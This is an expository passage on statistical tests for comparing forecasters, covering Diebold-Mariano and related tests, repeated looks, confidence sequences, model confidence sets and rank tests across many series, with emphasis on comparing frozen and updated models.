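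A common rule includes H−1 lags for forecasts H steps ahead, and so none for one-step forecasts, because the errors of the best possible one-step forecaster are unpredictable. But a frozen model that has fallen behind a drifting series can miss in the same direction for hundreds of steps, so a comparison with an updated model should include the autocovariances even at a horizon of one. Many programs multiply γ(j) by 1 − j/(L+1), which gives longer lags less weight and prevents the estimate of V from becoming negative.

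The long-run variance of d(t) would be 4 if the two forecasters' errors were independent of each other and over time, and normally distributed with variance 1. Errors in forecasting the same series are usually much more alike, because both contain the same unpredictable noise. Suppose B's only errors are noise of variance 1, and A's forecasts differ from B's by small random amounts with a mean square of δ. Most of the noise then cancels in d(t), leaving a variance of only about 4δ, so z is about √(δ·n)/2. The extra error of 0.10 that a ten-parameter model has after 100 training values would typically become significant after about 150 steps, compared with about 1,500 if the variance were 4. Comparing separate error bars for two CumMSE scores therefore discards most of the evidence.

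The test works with any loss function, and the errors can be biased, far from normal and correlated with each other. But it requires the mean and autocovariances of d(t) to be stable over time.

### Models and forecasting methods

Diebold and Mariano took the forecasts as given. If the forecasts come from models with estimated parameters, an analyst has to decide whether to test the models themselves or the models together with their estimation errors.

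West (1996), in *Asymptotic Inference about Predictive Ability*, tests the null hypothesis that two models would be equally accurate with their population parameters, the values that the estimates would approach with unlimited data. In the theory, both the training sample and the test sample grow without limit, so estimation error eventually disappears.

This approach fails for nested models, where one model is a special case of the other. If the smaller model is correct, the true values of the larger model's extra parameters are zero. At the true parameter values, the two models make identical forecasts, so d(t) is zero at every step, its variance is zero, and the ratio z no longer follows a normal distribution. Clark and McCracken (2001) derived the distributions that apply instead, whose critical values depend on the number of extra parameters and on the lengths of the training and test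 samples. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, add a random perturbation to the numerator and denominator of the Diebold-Mariano statistic, which removes the need to determine first whether the models overlap.

*Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2006) compares whole forecasting methods, each consisting of a model, an estimation procedure and a choice of estimation data. Its null hypothesis uses the estimated parameters, including their estimation errors, and conditions on what is known at the time of the forecast.

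Which forecaster is better can depend on which of the two hypotheses is tested. Suppose a correct model has ten parameters, and a simpler model has two but a misfit of 0.05. With population parameters, the larger model is better by 0.05. When both are estimated on a rolling window of 100 values with noise of variance 1, the larger model has an extra error of 0.10 and the simpler one has 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07, so the simpler model is the better choice for someone who has to issue forecasts tomorrow.

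Giacomini and White keep estimation error in the theory by capping the estimation window at a fixed number of recent observations while the test sample grows without limit. Nested models cause no difficulty with this cap, because their estimates never converge to the population values and their forecasts never become identical. The cap rules out an expanding window.

In its simplest form, Giacomini and White's one-step statistic is Σd(t) / √Σd(t)². It needs no autocovariances, because under the null hypothesis past information does not help predict d(t). The analyst can also test whether particular information, such as the latest value of d(t) or a recession indicator, predicts the next differential. If it does, Giacomini and White suggest using it to choose the forecaster for the next step. In their simulations, with 368 monthly values and estimation windows of 60 to 240 months, the test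 detected an autocorrelation of 0.15 to 0.2 in d(t) more than half the time.

This null hypothesis is very demanding. With squared loss, and with μ as the expected outcome given the past, the expected differential is

(B's forecast − A's forecast) × (2μ − A's forecast − B's forecast).

If the forecasts differ, this is zero only when μ lies exactly halfway between them. Forecasts of 4 and 6 satisfy the condition for μ = 5, but forecasts of 4 and 5.5 do not. *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* (Zhu and Timmermann, 2020) shows that estimated models fail this condition in many situations, because it would require the series to depend on the forecasters' past estimation errors. Rejecting the hypothesis that the condition holds therefore tells an analyst little. Equal accuracy on average is a more plausible hypothesis, but under it d(t) can be strongly autocorrelated.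 Zhu and Timmermann found that when the Giacomini-White test is used for this hypothesis, its error rate can be far from the intended one, even with popular corrections for autocorrelation.

### Testing a frozen model against an updated one

A frozen autoregression and its updated copy are the same model used with two forecasting methods. They have the same population parameters, so West's null hypothesis is true for them by construction, and testing it cannot show whether updating improves the forecasts. Clark and McCracken's tests cannot show this either, because neither copy has extra parameters.

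Giacomini and White's idea of a forecasting method fits this comparison, but their test can fail when a model is frozen. They claimed that the test statistic is approximately normal in long tests. McCracken (2020), in *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability*, gave a counterexample in which the statistic grows without limit even though the null hypothesis is true. A 2019 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, traces the problem to parameters estimated once on a fixed window.

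For example, suppose a series is pure noise around zero with variance 1. Forecaster A always forecasts the average of 100 training values, and forecaster B always forecasts the average of a different 100. Before anyone collects the training data, both have the same expected squared error, 1.01. Now suppose the averages turn out to be 0.12 and 0.05. Because these forecasts never change, A's expected squared error is higher than B's by 0.12² − 0.05² = 0.012 at every step. The Diebold-Mariano z will be about 2.7 after 1,000 steps and 8.5 after 10,000.

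The test correctly shows that this particular A is worse than this particular B, but not that A's method is worse, because another training sample could reverse the order. The same limit applies to comparing a frozen model with an updated one. A reasonable approach is to take the two sequences of forecasts as given, apply the Diebold-Mariano test with autocovariances in the variance estimate, and limit the conclusion to the model frozen on the date used. Claims about freezing in general need several freezing dates or many series. The test is most reliable when the series is stable and the updated model uses a rolling window, because the expected loss differential is then roughly constant.

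Diebold supports this narrow reading in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2015), where he wrote that the test was intended for comparing forecasts, not models, and that much of the large literature built on it uses it for models. Someone who wants to know which model is correct can fit both to the whole sample and compare them with a criterion such as BIC, which is simpler and uses all the data. His objection does not apply to a choice between a frozen and an updated forecaster, because the user cares about their forecasts. In a comment on his article, Hansen and Timmermann (2015) replied that the test would have had limited success if it had worked only for judgmental forecasts, such as those in surveys, because few such data exist.

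### Differences that change during the test

Comparisons of frozen and updated models often violate the Diebold-Mariano test's requirement that the expected score differential be stable, because a model refitted on an expanding window improves as data accumulate and a frozen model gets worse under drift. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, proved that if the expected differential varies over time, the test's probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis approaches zero as the sample grows, instead of staying at 5%. The test will still detect a real average difference eventually, but it may need more data.

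The test loses power because the estimate of V includes the change in the mean as if it were noise. Suppose the expected differential is −0.30 in the first half of a test and 0.40 in the second, so the average is again 0.05. The expected differential is then 0.35 from the average at every step, on the same side for thousands of steps in a row. With 50 weighted lags, this adds about 0.35² × 51 = 6.2 to the estimated long-run variance. If the true value is 4, the estimate is about 10.2, and z after 10,000 steps falls from 2.5 to 1.6.

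Plotting the running sum of d(t), instead of only computing its mean, makes such changes visible. Goyal and Welch (2008) used these plots to study forecasts of stock returns, with the historical average return as the benchmark. The line rises while the model beats the benchmark and falls while it does worse. They found that much of the apparent success of many forecasting models came from the oil shock of 1973 to 1975.

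In the earlier example, A's squared error is always 1.0, while B's is 3.0 during a burn-in of 100 steps and 0.8 afterwards. The running sum of A's squared error minus B's falls to −200 at step 100 and then rises by 0.2 per step. B becomes the better forecaster at this low point, but the CumMSE curves do not cross until step 1,100. The slope between any two points on the running sum is the average difference in squared error per step, so a reader can compare the forecasters over any period from its start and end points.

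Random variation also produces convincing slopes. If two forecasters are equally accurate and V is 4, the sum has a standard deviation of 63 after 1,000 steps. *Forecast Comparisons in Unstable Environments* (Giacomini and Rossi, 2010) introduced the fluctuation test for this problem. It computes a Diebold-Mariano statistic on a sliding window and compares the largest value with a higher threshold than usual, because the analyst is searching many windows. With a window of 30% of the test period, the 5% threshold is about 3.0. Over 1,000 steps with V = 4, the mean differential in some window of 300 steps must therefore exceed 0.35 to be significant, compared with 0.23 for a single window fixed in advance.

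### Repeated looks

The 5% error rate of the Diebold-Mariano test applies when the analyst tests once, at a time chosen in advance. A plot of CumMSE makes it easy to check the gap at every step and stop the test when it looks convincing. If the forecasters are equally accurate, and the analyst looks at equally spaced times and stops as soon as z passes 1.96 in either direction, the chance of a false finding rises with the number of looks.

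| Looks | Chance of a false finding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

With no limit on the number of looks, a false finding is certain to occur eventually.

Trying several starting points for the test likewise raises the chance of a false finding. If the forecasts do not depend on the starting point, choosing the most favourable of five equally spaced ones also gives a 14% chance of a false finding. A frozen model's forecasts do depend on it, because a later start gives the model more training data. Hansen and Timmermann found in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation* (2012) that false findings are most likely when the test period is short, while the test detects real differences best when the period is long. They proposed a statistic that allows for several splits.

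### Confidence sequences

Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, use confidence sequences. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each step, with a 95% probability that every interval contains the true value at its step. An ordinary 95% interval has that probability only at a single step chosen in advance. With a confidence sequence, the analyst can check the results whenever new data arrive, stop at any time, or continue past the planned end of the test.

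The true value here is the average, over the steps so far, of each step's expected differential given the past. It may change over time and even change sign. Choe and Ramdas do not need to assume that the series is stationary or to estimate the autocovariances.

For normally distributed differentials with standard deviation σ, the interval at step t extends on either side of the observed mean by

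σ·√[(t + ρ)·ln((t + ρ)/(0.05²·ρ))] / t.

The analyst chooses ρ in advance to make the interval narrowest at a particular step. The table uses σ = 2, so the variance is 4 as before, and sets ρ to 1,218, the best choice for step 10,000.

| Steps | Ordinary 95% interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.39 | ±1.79 |
| 1,000 | ±0.124 | ±0.242 |
| 10,000 | ±0.039 | ±0.061 |
| 100,000 | ±0.012 | ±0.021 |

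Even at its best, the confidence sequence is about 55% wider than the ordinary interval, so it needs about 2.4 times as many steps to reach the same width. A mean difference of 0.05 is significant by the ordinary interval after 10,000 steps, but the confidence sequence does not exclude zero until about step 15,000. The confidence sequence is also very wide early in the test, when an analyst might most want to stop.

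Choe and Ramdas's main results require a known limit on the size of the differentials. The formula above must then use the largest σ that the limit allows. If differentials can lie anywhere between −1 and 1 but have a standard deviation of 0.1, the interval is ten times as wide as it needs to be. Their preferred version, the empirical Bernstein confidence sequence, reduces this excess width by using the variance observed so far. Squared errors have no upper limit unless the series and the forecasts stay within a fixed range. When no limit is known, Choe and Ramdas give an approximate version that requires little more than a finite variance, but its guarantee holds only in long samples.

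In a simulation of 10,000 steps with abrupt changes, the ordinary intervals missed the true average at some step far more than 5% of the time. The confidence sequences with an exact guarantee never missed it, so they were wider than necessary.

Choe and Ramdas compared forecasts by the news site FiveThirtyEight with forecasts derived from betting odds for 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The forecasts from betting odds had a lower average Brier loss, by between 0.0006 and 0.0027 per game. This difference is tiny but unlikely to be due to chance.

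A forecaster can be better at some steps without being better on average. Suppose one forecaster is slightly better every seventh day and much worse on all the others. A test of the hypothesis that this forecaster is never better would reject it, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the forecaster is better overall. Giacomini and White's null hypothesis also concerns every step, so rejecting it doesn't show that one forecaster is better on average either. Choe and Ramdas found strong evidence that one method of forecasting rain at Frankfurt airport had been better at some time between 2012 and 2017, but not that it had been better on average.

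Stopping at any time is valid only if the decision to stop uses no information beyond what the method takes into account. In *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2026), Choe and Ramdas tested whether a sequence of zeros and ones was random, using a measure of evidence that should average at most 1 when it is. They stopped at the first run of five zeros in the raw data, but the measure used only a transformed version of the data. It averaged 1.39 even though the data were random. Their correction makes the measure valid again but loses some of the evidence.

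### More than two forecasters

A study with ten forecasters has 45 pairs to compare. If 45 independent tests each had a 5% chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one would be 90%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. This raises the threshold for z from 1.96 to about 3.26, which makes real differences harder to detect.

The model confidence set (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) compares all the forecasters together instead of testing each pair separately. The analyst first tests whether all the forecasters are equally accurate. If the test rejects equal accuracy, the analyst removes the forecaster with the worst standardised loss and tests the rest again, until the test no longer rejects. In long samples, the remaining set contains the best forecaster with at least 95% probability. The analyst usually finds the critical values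 by resampling blocks of the loss differentials, which preserves their autocorrelation.

When the test is uninformative, many models remain in the set. If a model's frozen and updated versions both remain, the data do not show which is better. The procedure also assumes that the loss differentials are stationary, so a frozen model that gets steadily worse causes the same problem here as in the Diebold-Mariano test.

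### Tests over many series

The Diebold-Mariano test estimates the uncertainty in the mean differential from its variation over time within one series. A benchmark with 500 series often has only one forecast period for each. If an analyst computed z from a column of those 500 differentials, the autocovariances would be meaningless because neighbouring rows would come from different series. The differentials could also be in different units. Moghadasi and Ghaderi avoid the name "Diebold-Mariano" for their comparison of thirteen forecasters because their test compares errors across series.

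They use ranks instead. The Friedman test ranks the forecasters on each series and tests whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would allow. If they do, the Nemenyi test finds which pairs differ. Two forecasters are distinguishable if their average ranks differ by more than a critical distance,

q·√[k(k + 1)/(6N)],

where k is the number of forecasters, N is the number of series, and q is a constant that increases with k.

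On 29 daily exchange-rate series, the Friedman test detected no difference among the thirteen forecasters, although their mean scaled errors ranged from 2.39 to 3.23. On electricity data, the classical Theta method had the best average rank, but the test did not show that it was better than six others. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore credit pretrained models with winning five of their seven groups of series, although a pretrained model had the best average rank in six.

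The critical distance grows with the number of forecasters compared, so adding poor methods can hide differences between good ones, as Hewamalage and colleagues warn. With five forecasters and 100 series, the critical distance is 0.61. Adding five forecasters that always come last leaves the average ranks of the original five unchanged but raises the critical distance to 1.36. Two of the original five with average ranks of 2 and 3 would then no longer be distinguishable. Adding series lowers the critical distance. With ten forecasters and 1,000 series it is 0.43, so even small differences in average rank become significant.

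These rank tests treat the series as independent, which they rarely are. For example, a heatwave affects the electricity use of every customer in a region at once. If the differentials of 500 series have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, their average is only about as precise as the average of 10 independent series.

A test with many time steps can avoid this problem. The analyst puts the differentials on a common scale, averages them over all the series at each step, and applies the Diebold-Mariano test to the resulting sequence. Shocks that hit many series at once show up as variation in that sequence, so the long-run variance includes them.
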